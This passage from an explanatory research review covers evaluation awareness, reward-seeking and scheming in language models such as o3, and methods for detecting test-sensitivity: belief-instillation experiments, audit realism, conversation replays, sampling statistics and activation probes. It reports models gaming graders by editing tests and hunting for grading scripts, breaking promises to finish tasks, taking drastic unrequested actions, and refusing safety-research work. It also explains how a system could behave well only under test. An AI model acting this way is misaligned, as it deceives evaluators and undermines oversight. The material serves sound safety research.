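The author illustrates this with a partly fictional guard in the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners. The guard has read the lead researcher's earlier work and guesses that the study is meant to show how prisons make people cruel. When he is harsh, the researchers sound excited, so he becomes harsher. They conclude that the prison environment made him cruel, but he was acting on his guess about the study.

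A language model also begins reinforcement learning with knowledge of reward models, graders and alignment tests, because its pretraining text describes them. Even if the model has no goals involving them, this knowledge is enough to produce occasional guesses about what a task is checking, and reinforcement learning strengthens the guessing where it raises the score. These early guesses account for the initial rate of reward-seeking that Meinke's model of varied training assumes but does not explain.

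The author expects models to reason about evaluation less often in new situations that contain no signs of a test, and when someone credibly tells them that nobody is evaluating them. Models that reason better and know more about AI training should do it more often, and how strongly a model pursues goals should matter less. But a schemer should keep pursuing its goal in any setting.

The predictions about removing signs of a test are less decisive than they look. A schemer that was sure nobody was testing it would also have little reason to think about tests, but it would act differently, because it would be free to pursue its goal openly. Researchers who only counted remarks about evaluation could therefore mistake a schemer for a harmless guesser.

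Schoen reported observations that fit the prediction about cues. The late version of o3 hardly ever reasoned about oversight in simple coding tasks or single-turn chats. It usually didn't in scenarios where the user explicitly permitted a risky action, such as deleting a code repository, either. It reasoned about oversight at length in only one of about 100 variants, where the user wanted a convincing phishing email for a training course. Following the instructions in that variant might really have been wrong, so there was more reason to consider what the grader would reward.

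The author concedes that the main evidence is ambiguous. The published results for o3 come from situations that resemble evaluations, so they can't show what the model would do elsewhere. The late version also searched for a grading script and tried to open it. The author suggests this was an extension of its guessing, because its reasoning mentioned no goal beyond the score. But a schemer might search for the script too. A sceptic could also attribute the behaviour to sycophancy or overzealous instruction-following. The author proposes testing this with a rigid, impersonal rubric that conflicts with the task, since a model that followed such a rubric would not be flattering anyone.

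Even if the argument is right, the model may still have intent. It meets the working criterion of intent towards its tester if it would act differently when it expected the grader to want something else, whether or not an earlier goal led it to behave this way.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change. The obvious way to change those beliefs is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. With this method, early and late versions of o3 both favoured what the grader preferred, but neither did so consistently more than the other. Some models treated the prompt as a possible trap. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader's preference by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. Adding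 a one-line label that suggested a hidden catch turned these into slight preferences against the grader, of 9 and 5 points.

The researchers therefore instilled the beliefs by training models on invented articles, memos and transcripts. They trained one copy of a model on about 4,600 documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred one style of Python code and about 4,600 in which another party preferred the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The other party was the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. The style choices were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described each party's preferences but never how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

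Giving the two parties opposite preferences solved a problem from the researchers' earlier trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required a certain style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted the same thing. Using opposite preferences also helps to rule out simple cues. Both copies read about both styles and both parties, so mentioning a grader or a style can't alone explain why the copies behave differently.

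The researchers measured the difference as

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

R₁ is the share of answers in a given style when the grader prefers that style and the other party prefers the opposite. R₂ is the share in the same style when the preferences are swapped. Logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. Unlike a difference in percentages, Δ can be large even when a style is very common or very rare.

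To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the party each version was trained to please. However, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

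They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from early to late in its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The growth in preference for the grader was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises.

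In another experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model then faced a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted tool, and it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with Δ calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Δ |
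|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A fixed habit can't easily explain the late version's results, because both copies saw the same task with the same cues. Before training on any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, so it seems to have acted from the start as though finishing was what counted. The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. A scenario about falsifying reports gave a similar pattern, with a large gap only in the late version.

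Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems with two ways of building a list, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b preferred the grader's choice by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the preference rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the training on coding tasks seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

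These experiments are good evidence of reward-seeking rather than habit, but they can't distinguish reward-seeking from scheming. The researchers count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The same method could help separate the two. One set of documents would say that developers retrain models with high scores, and another would say that developers leave those models unchanged, with the grader's preference the same in both. A schemer that wanted to avoid retraining should respond to the difference, while a model that cared only about the score should not.

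The rise during o3's training may be partly due to better recall, since the late version recalled the documents more often in its reasoning. When the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the rise remained, but on ten of the tests this left at most 1.1% of the early version's answers. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The researchers warn that a failure to find the effect in a new model could mean only that the documents hadn't worked properly. That might be why the method found no similar rise in Olmo 3.

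### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

In 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why models are so useful when there is no grader if reinforcement learning teaches them to pursue a grader's approval. The question followed a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so often in tests by the independent evaluator METR that METR could not give it a meaningful score. Yet nostalgebraist used the same model almost every day for programming and could not recall it cheating.

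He distinguishes reflexes, which stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, from flexible reward pursuit, which adapts to circumstances. Claude Fable 5, for example, has verbal habits that training probably rewarded because a judge model scored them highly. If a user says these habits are irritating, the model can explain well why they are, but it keeps using them. A model that flexibly pursues reward would try another way to get an answer key if the first failed, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face must have done.

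According to nostalgebraist, the bad effects of reinforcement learning that people meet in ordinary use are almost all reflexes. Flexible pursuit appears mainly in what he calls graded episodes, such as benchmark problems, with a definite task and a result that someone could score. He compares this to a person who studied the marking scheme at school and doesn't look for one at work, but would do so again in an exam. Like Hacker Opus, a model with this pattern would behave worse when it expected a grade.

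His own evidence is informal. When he gives a model a number to raise, it finds solutions that raise the number but defeat the purpose. It uses better judgement when he gives it the same criteria as guidance, without a score. He says he doesn't know whether his general claim is true, but thinks it would be easy to test.

He also objects to defining metagaming as reasoning about oversight outside the scenario. Whether the grading is part of a scenario depends on what the prompt's author intended, which the model can only infer from the prompt. In one published example, the model has to say whether a text is part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. A model could hardly answer that without thinking about who was asking and why.

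Schoen accepts that the definition needs work and says this example was meant to show how tangled the reasoning can become. In clearer cases, the model considers a monitor that the task never mentions. Schoen also denies that the researchers were trying to catch the model being evil, since their study described metagaming as broadly useful and not harmful in itself.

They disagree more sharply about ordinary use. Schoen argues that nostalgebraist relies too heavily on his own experience, because other people regularly find models cheating in everyday programming. Schoen also cites the experiment with opposing beliefs as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader will reward. Developers probably train models on open-ended work too, using other models to grade the results, so a model that behaves well on such work, for example when designing software, may still be doing what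 earned a high score.

In reply, nostalgebraist said that he already accepted that models adapt to their beliefs about graders, and that other people's reports of cheating were compatible with his view because people set models different kinds of task. Schoen thought this a much weaker and more reasonable claim than the original essay seemed to make. Both therefore accept that models can pursue a grader's approval flexibly and that the context affects how they do so. They still disagree about how much of this happens in ordinary work.

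The results from o3 don't settle the matter. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the kind of input. The growth was clear on short Python requests that a user might type, which counts somewhat against nostalgebraist's view. But such requests also look like benchmark questions, and the versions of o3 tested had not yet had the safety training that might have changed their behaviour with users.

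A better experiment would instil opposing beliefs about the grader in two copies of a released model, then give both copies real programming requests, each presented once as a message in an ongoing conversation and once as a self-contained task with a score. The copies should differ much more when there is a score if nostalgebraist is right, but should also differ substantially in conversation if Schoen is right. The researchers would have to keep the length of the work and the amount of human supervision the same because, as one commenter on the exchange pointed out, graded tasks tend to be longer and less supervised, and this might be the real reason for the cheating.

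The same two copies could show whether a bad habit is a reflex. Suppose a model tends to exaggerate its success, and one copy believes that graders reward exaggeration while the other believes that they punish it. If both copies exaggerate equally, the habit is probably not an attempt to please the grader.

### Unstated intent, and harm without intent

A model may act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In their own check for disbelief, they searched about 80,000 responses and found only one in which a model suspected that the information from the documents might be fake, but the search could not detect suspicions that the models left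 out of their reasoning.

A long-term goal behind reward-seeking could be even harder to detect. Schoen argues that a model might start seeking reward because this served such a goal, then come to rely on a simple rule of getting the highest score. Because the rule works so well in training, the model's reasoning would rarely need to include the goal, and would look just like that of a model whose only goal was a high score.

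Another researcher objected that a schemer would avoid crude cheating because it alerts developers that something is wrong, so the crude cheating in o3's late training would count against scheming. Schoen replied that developers seldom respond to such cheating with retraining heavy enough to remove a hidden goal, so a schemer might reasonably judge the risk small. Schoen doubts that this version of o3 could pursue a hidden goal coherently for long, but maintains that you can't tell from its behaviour and reasoning which kind of reward-seeker it was.

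A model without intent towards its tester can still do harm. If it falsifies safety logs whenever a situation looks real, people will rely on false logs whether the cause is a habit or a plan. The cause matters more when someone tries to prevent the harm. If a habit depends on one cue, evaluators who remove that cue will see the falsification, whereas a reward-seeker or a schemer may work out from other evidence that it is being tested. But a habit can be harder to correct by supervision, because a model that falsifies logs out of habit will continue even when someone checks them, while a reward-seeker may stop once it learns of the checks.

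## Detecting test-sensitivity by comparing behaviour

An evaluator who suspects that a model falsifies safety logs only when a situation looks real has to watch it in both kinds of situation. For requests that match in everything except how test-like they are, the basic measure is

gap = rate of the behaviour in tests − rate of the behaviour in deployment

If a model falsifies 1% of logs in tests and 6% in deployment, the test rate minus the deployment rate is −5 percentage points. The safety validity gap drops the sign, but the sign shows whether tests make a model look better or worse than it is.

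Some of any difference in behaviour between conditions is noise. To estimate how much, Nayan and colleagues included 120 harmless prompts that they kept identical in every condition. Compliance on these prompts differed between conditions by 0.14 percentage points on average and by at most 0.83 points, which is one prompt out of 120.

### How large the gap can be

The inputs set an upper limit on the gap. Suppose that a system follows a fixed policy and shows the behaviour with probability π(x) on input x. If t(x) and d(x) are the probabilities of that input in tests and in deployment, then

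gap = Σ π(x) × (t(x) − d(x))

The sum is largest when a policy shows the behaviour on every input that is more common in tests and on no others. It then equals the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of input. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines this distance as the largest difference in the probability of any one event under two distributions. No fixed policy can have a gap larger than this distance, in either direction.

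Suppose that test and deployment inputs differ only in how often their timestamps end in two zeros, which happens in 30% of test inputs and 10% of deployment inputs. The distance between the two sets of inputs is then 0.2. A system that misbehaves whenever the timestamp does not end in two zeros will misbehave in 70% of tests and 90% of deployment, a gap of 20 percentage points, which is the largest that this distance allows.

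The distance also limits how well anyone can tell test inputs from deployment inputs. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has an error rate of (1 − distance)/2, so in this example it is right 60% of the time. Evaluators could rule out a gap if they knew that even the best possible classifier could only guess, but in practice they know only how one particular classifier did. A reviewer who reads the messages and ignores the timestamps will be right half the time, even though the system can still use the timestamps. Srivastava uses a cryptographic key to construct an extreme case in which every deployment input triggers the unsafe behaviour, but a tester without the key has no feasible way to find an input that does.

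Small differences can also add up over a long session. If messages are independent and the distance for one message is 0.02, the distance for a hundred can be as high as 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. An agent that reads hundreds of files and tool results may therefore have far more evidence about whether it is being tested than any one of them provides.

A classifier's success is more informative than its failure, because success proves that a cue exists. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, and people reached 0.92. Both did better on agentic tasks than on chats. An AUROC of A implies a distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), which is about 0.42 for Gemini. A policy that changed its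 behaviour according to Gemini's judgement could therefore have a gap of 42 points or more between tests and real use on these inputs. However, the tests and the real conversations came from different sources and often concerned different tasks, so Gemini might do much worse on matched requests.

### Making tests resemble real use

One way to detect test-sensitivity is to make a test more realistic and see whether behaviour changes. Much of this work uses Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits, in which an auditor model plays the user and invents the results of the target model's tool calls.

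In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a model might suspect a test. The environment can look fake, for example because a tool returns implausible output, or the task can be one that models rarely meet outside tests. To study the environment alone, they summarised real tasks that staff at the UK AI Security Institute had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They then had Petri simulate sessions on the same tasks, with a system prompt and tools modelled on the real ones. When shown one real and one simulated session, most Claude models picked out the simulated one less often than chance, and the best model was right 62% of the time.

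The models still recognised that they were being tested when a scenario offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often remarked on the high stakes. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in these scenarios, but concede that a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection. They also argue that suspicion caused by the task undermines a test less if the same task occurs in deployment, because the model would be suspicious there too.

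Later models are harder to convince that an audit is real. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures the realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model judges an audit more realistic than a real transcript. A perfect imitation would score 50%. The paper tests two ways to make audits more realistic. In the first, the auditor drafts four versions of each message, a copy of the target model criticises them, the auditor revises each twice, and the copy picks the most realistic. In the second, the target runs inside a real programming agent's software, while the auditor still controls what the target sees.

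| Model | Original audits | With revised messages | Original coding audits | With real agent software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Even the improved audits had win rates well below 50%. Part of the gain from the revised messages may also reflect one judge's preferences, since the model that chose them also scored the finished audits. When the researchers recreated 50 real coding tasks, so that the task itself could not reveal the audit, neither improvement alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The near-parity that Souly and colleagues found for ordinary tasks therefore may not hold for newer models.

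Revising the messages also changed what some audits tested. GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in the original audits came largely from drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to contact. The revised audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 behaved better. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse, because the harmful requests in the revised audits were hidden in routine work instead of stated openly. Neither change in behaviour is good evidence of test-sensitivity, since the models were responding to different situations.

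A more realistic test can also leave behaviour unchanged. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for audits of reward hacking. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models cheated about as often as before. Recognising a test may have had little effect on their cheating, or the audits may still have contained enough cues to sustain the effect.

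Realistic wording does little to disguise a test if the plot reveals it. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a prompt generator produced individual messages that were hard to tell from real ones, but long audits built from them were still easy to recognise as tests. The judge model's reasoning cited the narrative structure and the harmful nature of the scenario.

### Replaying real conversations

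Evaluators can use real past conversations instead of inventing scenarios. OpenAI published an early version of this approach, production evaluations, in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed it into a forecasting method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a real conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Language-model graders then check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

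To see whether replayed conversations look like tests, the researchers compared them with real ones and with traditional tests, using GPT-5.2 throughout.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
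| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise the traditional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These are by far the best figures for any kind of test, but they don't rule out a cue in the replays. The difference of 0.26 points in the first row is only a lower limit on the total variation distance. The small differences in the other two rows are also unlikely to be due to chance, because each sample contains over 200,000 conversations. And GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model tested before release has to continue its predecessor's and might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

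Across three releases, replays correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

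The worst error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release and compared the results with its original behaviour. This comes close to measuring the gap for matched requests, because the model and the users' messages were the same in both cases. Most of the largest errors also appeared in this comparison, and the researchers suspect they came from differences in the software that generated the replies. A gap can therefore appear because a replay works differently from the real product, even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

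Agent sessions are harder to replay because the agent's actions depend on files and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the tools, giving it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When a judge was asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them.

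Replays show only how a model handles requests people made to its predecessor. They miss new uses that people find for a more capable model, and a single reply can't reveal misbehaviour that takes many steps. OpenAI still considers traditional tests better for risks that are rare but severe. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a compromise called LURE, which replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end.

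Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones, but not to set a safety threshold. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds have at most two user messages. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents as for the others.

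### Varying one cue at a time

Making a test more realistic usually changes many things at once. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini agents almost stopped committing sabotage after researchers made the environment more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. Either change could have caused the drop. If an evaluator changes only one suspected cue and the model's behaviour shifts, the model must depend on that cue or on something that changed with it.

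Nayan and colleagues found that neutral paraphrases of questions asking a model whether its developers are overseeing it significantly reduced accuracy in 13 of 36 models, and that different models shifted in opposite directions. An experiment on cues therefore needs a control that changes the wording but keeps the cue.

If behaviour doesn't change, the model may still be responding to other cues. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told in the system prompt that they were deployed still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were in an evaluation. With an empty system prompt, the probability was about as high or higher.

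Redundant cues are hard to detect by changing one cue at a time. Suppose that a model behaves well if it sees either a toy company name or a conveniently timed gap in the security logs. Removing one cue doesn't change the model's behaviour while the other remains, so an evaluator has to remove both to reveal the dependence. Ten suspected cues, each either present or absent, give 1,024 combinations. An evaluator can vary a random selection of cues in each prompt and estimate the average effect of each, but may still miss an effect that occurs only with one particular combination. This method also can't find a cue that nobody has thought of, such as the fixed numbers in Ofria's first test environment.

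### Keeping tests out of development

A held-out test is one that developers never use to train a model or choose between versions. It guards against memorised answers and lucky passes. In the earlier example of a developer choosing among ten versions, an ordinary flawed version that had passed by luck would probably fail a fresh set of scenarios. But the test-sensitive version would probably pass again, because new scenarios of the same kind would look just as staged.

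A test can be easy to recognise even when it is private. Two of the traditional tests in the study by Williams and colleagues were private OpenAI benchmarks, one of questions and one of programming tasks. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% and 99.5% of their transcripts as tests, about the same share as for the public benchmarks.

Held-out tests also become less reliable with use, because once a developer changes a model in response to a result, the test has become part of development. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews warnings that benchmarks overstate ability unless their creators protect, update or redesign them. LiveBench, for example, draws new questions from recent sources. If a model scores much higher on old questions than on equally difficult new ones, this suggests that development has fitted it to the old ones.

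Forecasts can be held out in a similar way. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved in deployment. They later corrected two errors in the figures they used for comparison, and both corrections made their method look worse. Because the original predictions were on record, readers can see how much the corrections mattered.

### How many samples a rare fault needs

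A fault that occurs with probability p on each request escapes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an evaluator needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

It takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests. With the 100,000 WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used, they had a 95% chance of seeing a fault only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

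One sighting of a fault is weak evidence of how common it is. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search for new kinds of misbehaviour would reliably notice one only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. On that assumption, even a search of 700,000 conversations could rule out only new kinds that occur at rates above about 0.003%.

Comparing two rates takes even more data. Suppose a fault occurs in one in 10,000 tests and two in 10,000 deployment requests. By the usual formula, an evaluator needs about 235,000 samples from each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Most evaluations would be far too small to show that the fault occurs twice as often in deployment as in tests.

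The Avida organisms that performed their tasks at random were an easy version of this problem. An organism that skips a task half the time has only a 3% chance of looking slow in all of five independent tests. Repetition works because the organism is as likely to perform the task in a test as outside it. It also works for a model that misbehaves at random once in 10,000 requests, though it takes thousands of times as many tests. But if a model never misbehaves when a certain cue is present, and every test contains that cue, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

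Evaluators can use fewer samples if they know which requests are most likely to produce a fault. Suppose a fault occurs in one in 10,000 requests overall, and 1% of requests account for 90% of its occurrences. Among those requests, the fault occurs 0.9% of the time, so about 330 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it. The evaluator can then estimate the overall rate by correcting for how rare those requests are. Williams and colleagues suggest this method for studying severe, rare faults, but it won't work for faults that occur on requests nobody suspects.

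### Watching deployment itself

Monitoring a deployed system shows how it behaves in real use, so testers can compare this with its behaviour in tests without having to imitate real use. Deployment also provides far more data than testing. If a product handles ten million requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 will occur about a thousand times a day. The main drawback of monitoring is that it finds a fault only after users have encountered it.

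Privacy limits what developers can examine. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details automatically. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and API use, as well as conversations with attached files, which they excluded for technical reasons. If a model behaves differently in confidential business work, a study like this won't detect it.

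Behaviour is also harder to judge in deployment than in a staged test. An evaluator who invents a safety log knows what it should contain, but a grader reading a real conversation may not be able to tell whether the model's report was true. People can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, and running twenty automatic graders on 700,000 conversations requires 14 million judgements, which takes a lot of computing.

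Grader errors matter most when faults are rare. Suppose a grader catches every fault but also flags 0.1% of harmless replies. Among 100,000 replies with ten real faults, it will flag about 110, only ten of which contain real faults. In tests by Souly and colleagues, an automatic grader reported some sabotage, but every report that people checked was a false alarm.

A change in the measured rate may also have nothing to do with testing. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Users' requests and developers' system prompts change over time. To attribute a gap to test-sensitivity, an evaluator needs tests and real conversations from the same period, with the same prompts and tools.

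Informal observation of real use can still support a test result. In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also refused during the researchers' own work, when they asked it to format text describing the scenarios, because the research involved deception. Two such incidents are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the refusals also happened outside tests.

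The hardest case for every comparison is a system that behaves well unless it is sure that it is in deployment. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* points out that such a system doesn't need to recognise tests, because it treats every uncertain situation as a possible test. More realistic tests would expose it only if they convinced it that it was in deployment, and monitoring would expose it only after it had behaved badly.

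## Detecting test-sensitivity inside the model

A system that behaves well whenever it might be in a test still has to compute whether it might be in one. A language model does this in its activations, the numbers the network produces as it processes text, and researchers may be able to find the result there. Reading the model's written reasoning is much easier, but remarks about tests can become rarer even as the model gets better at recognizing them.

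The UK AI Security Institute's results for two versions of Claude, which Donnelly and colleagues cite, fit this pattern. Opus 4.6 identified more tests than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned fewer unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%). If both measures cover the same interactions, Opus 4.6 could identify the test but had not mentioned it in at least 43% of them, and Opus 4.5 in at least 1.5%.

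Asking the model raises a possibility that it may not have considered during the task, so some of the 45.5% may be cases that it worked out only when asked. To learn what it recognised at the time, researchers need the activations from the original interaction.

The institute reported in December 2026 that written reasoning is also becoming a less complete guide in general. OpenAI similarly warns that metagaming may not remain legible in a model's reasoning as training continues.

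### How to build a probe and steer with it

A contrastive probe starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept of interest. One prompt might tell the model that it is talking to an AI evaluator, and its partner that it is talking to a real user. Researchers run the model on both and record its activation at a chosen layer and token. An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For n pairs, the difference between the mean activations is

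v = (1/n) Σ hᵢ(test) − (1/n) Σ hᵢ(real)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction v̂ of length 1. The probe's score for a new activation h is its projection onto that direction:

s(h) = v̂ · h

The dot means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding up the results. A high score means the activation lies far towards the test side. Topics that vary from pair to pair contribute little to v, because both prompts in a pair share them.

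Steering uses the same direction. While the model runs, researchers replace h with

h′ = h + αv̂

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. To remove the direction altogether, they subtract the whole projection:

h′ = h − (v̂ · h)v̂

Suppose that an activation consists of only two numbers. Two test prompts give (3, 4) and (5, 6), and their partners give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so v is (3, 4). Its length is 5, which makes v̂ equal to (0.6, 0.8). The test prompts score 6.4 on average and the ordinary ones 1.4, and a threshold halfway between them is 3.9. A new prompt with the activation (4, 3) scores

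0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8

The probe therefore classifies it as a test. Steering with α = −3 moves the activation to (2.2, 0.6), which scores 1.8, close to the average for ordinary prompts. Removing the direction moves it to (1.12, −0.84), which scores 0, lower than either ordinary prompt. So complete removal can push a model into a state it would not normally reach.

A good probe score shows only that the activations contain information about tests, which the model may never use. Steering can help show whether it does.

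### Ruling out other explanations

A probe can easily learn the format of tests. In the two-number example, suppose the first number reflects exam-style layout and the second reflects recognition of a test. An ordinary message at (1, 1) scores 1.4. If the user rewrites it with lettered options and the activation moves to (6, 1), the score rises to 4.4, above the threshold, though the second number hasn't changed. Devbunova's first probe made this mistake on almost all the users' messages rewritten as exam questions. Steering along such a direction would also change how the model responds to layout. To avoid this, researchers have to vary format and context independently when they build the probe and when they check it.

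Another control is to push the model equally hard in random directions, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.014 with v̂, so it barely changes the probe's score. If random pushes affect behaviour as much as a push along v̂, as some did in Opus 4.5, the effect isn't specific to tests.

Steering can also make a model less competent. A model that has lost track of its instructions may break a rule by accident, or miss an opportunity to break one. Researchers therefore need to measure performance on ordinary tasks at the same steering strength. Donnelly and colleagues used a question-answering benchmark and a separate set of chats to choose their steering strengths, which were pushes of 10% to 12% of the activation's length at each of six layers. When Anthropic suppressed representations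 of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, it tested the model's knowledge of biology as well as its behaviour.

A direction can also represent both a model's recognition of a situation and its choice of how to act. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates the two, using one probe for the context and another for the choice of action. In a model trained to behave differently under evaluation, steering along a context direction made the test behaviour more common without a proportional increase in how often the model mentioned tests. Further experiments suggested, however, that saying it is being tested reinforces the model's change in behaviour.

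The same work shows that steering recipes can transfer poorly between models. Of four contrasts borrowed from Claude's system cards, only the one between fiction and reality worked on Kimi K2.5, and it changed the model's harmfulness along with its awareness. A new contrast could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm in both directions and at every strength, so this result can't show that awareness itself makes Kimi behave better.

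### A model that writes type hints under evaluation

Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model would behave if it did not recognise the test. If steering changes its behaviour, the result may be its true deployment behaviour or something the steering produced. Tim Hua, Andrew Qin, Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda addressed this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by training a model whose behaviour they knew in both evaluation and deployment. The model writes type hints in Python code when it is being evaluated and leaves them out in deployment. It also treats any contact with Wood Labs, a fictional company that evaluates AI, as an evaluation.

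Donnelly and colleagues report that steering towards deployment reduced the type hints. This moved the model towards its known deployment behaviour, as an evaluator would want in a safety test. However, steering may not have fully restored that behaviour, and the direction may work less well on models that recognise tests in other ways.

A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a simpler version of the model to study how much of its recognition of tests went unstated. This version, based on a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, was further trained only on documents saying that evaluators prefer professional formatting with type hints, while users prefer minimal code. The prompts stated explicitly whether it was being evaluated or deployed.

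| Condition | Type hints in evaluation | Type hints in deployment | Remarks about evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
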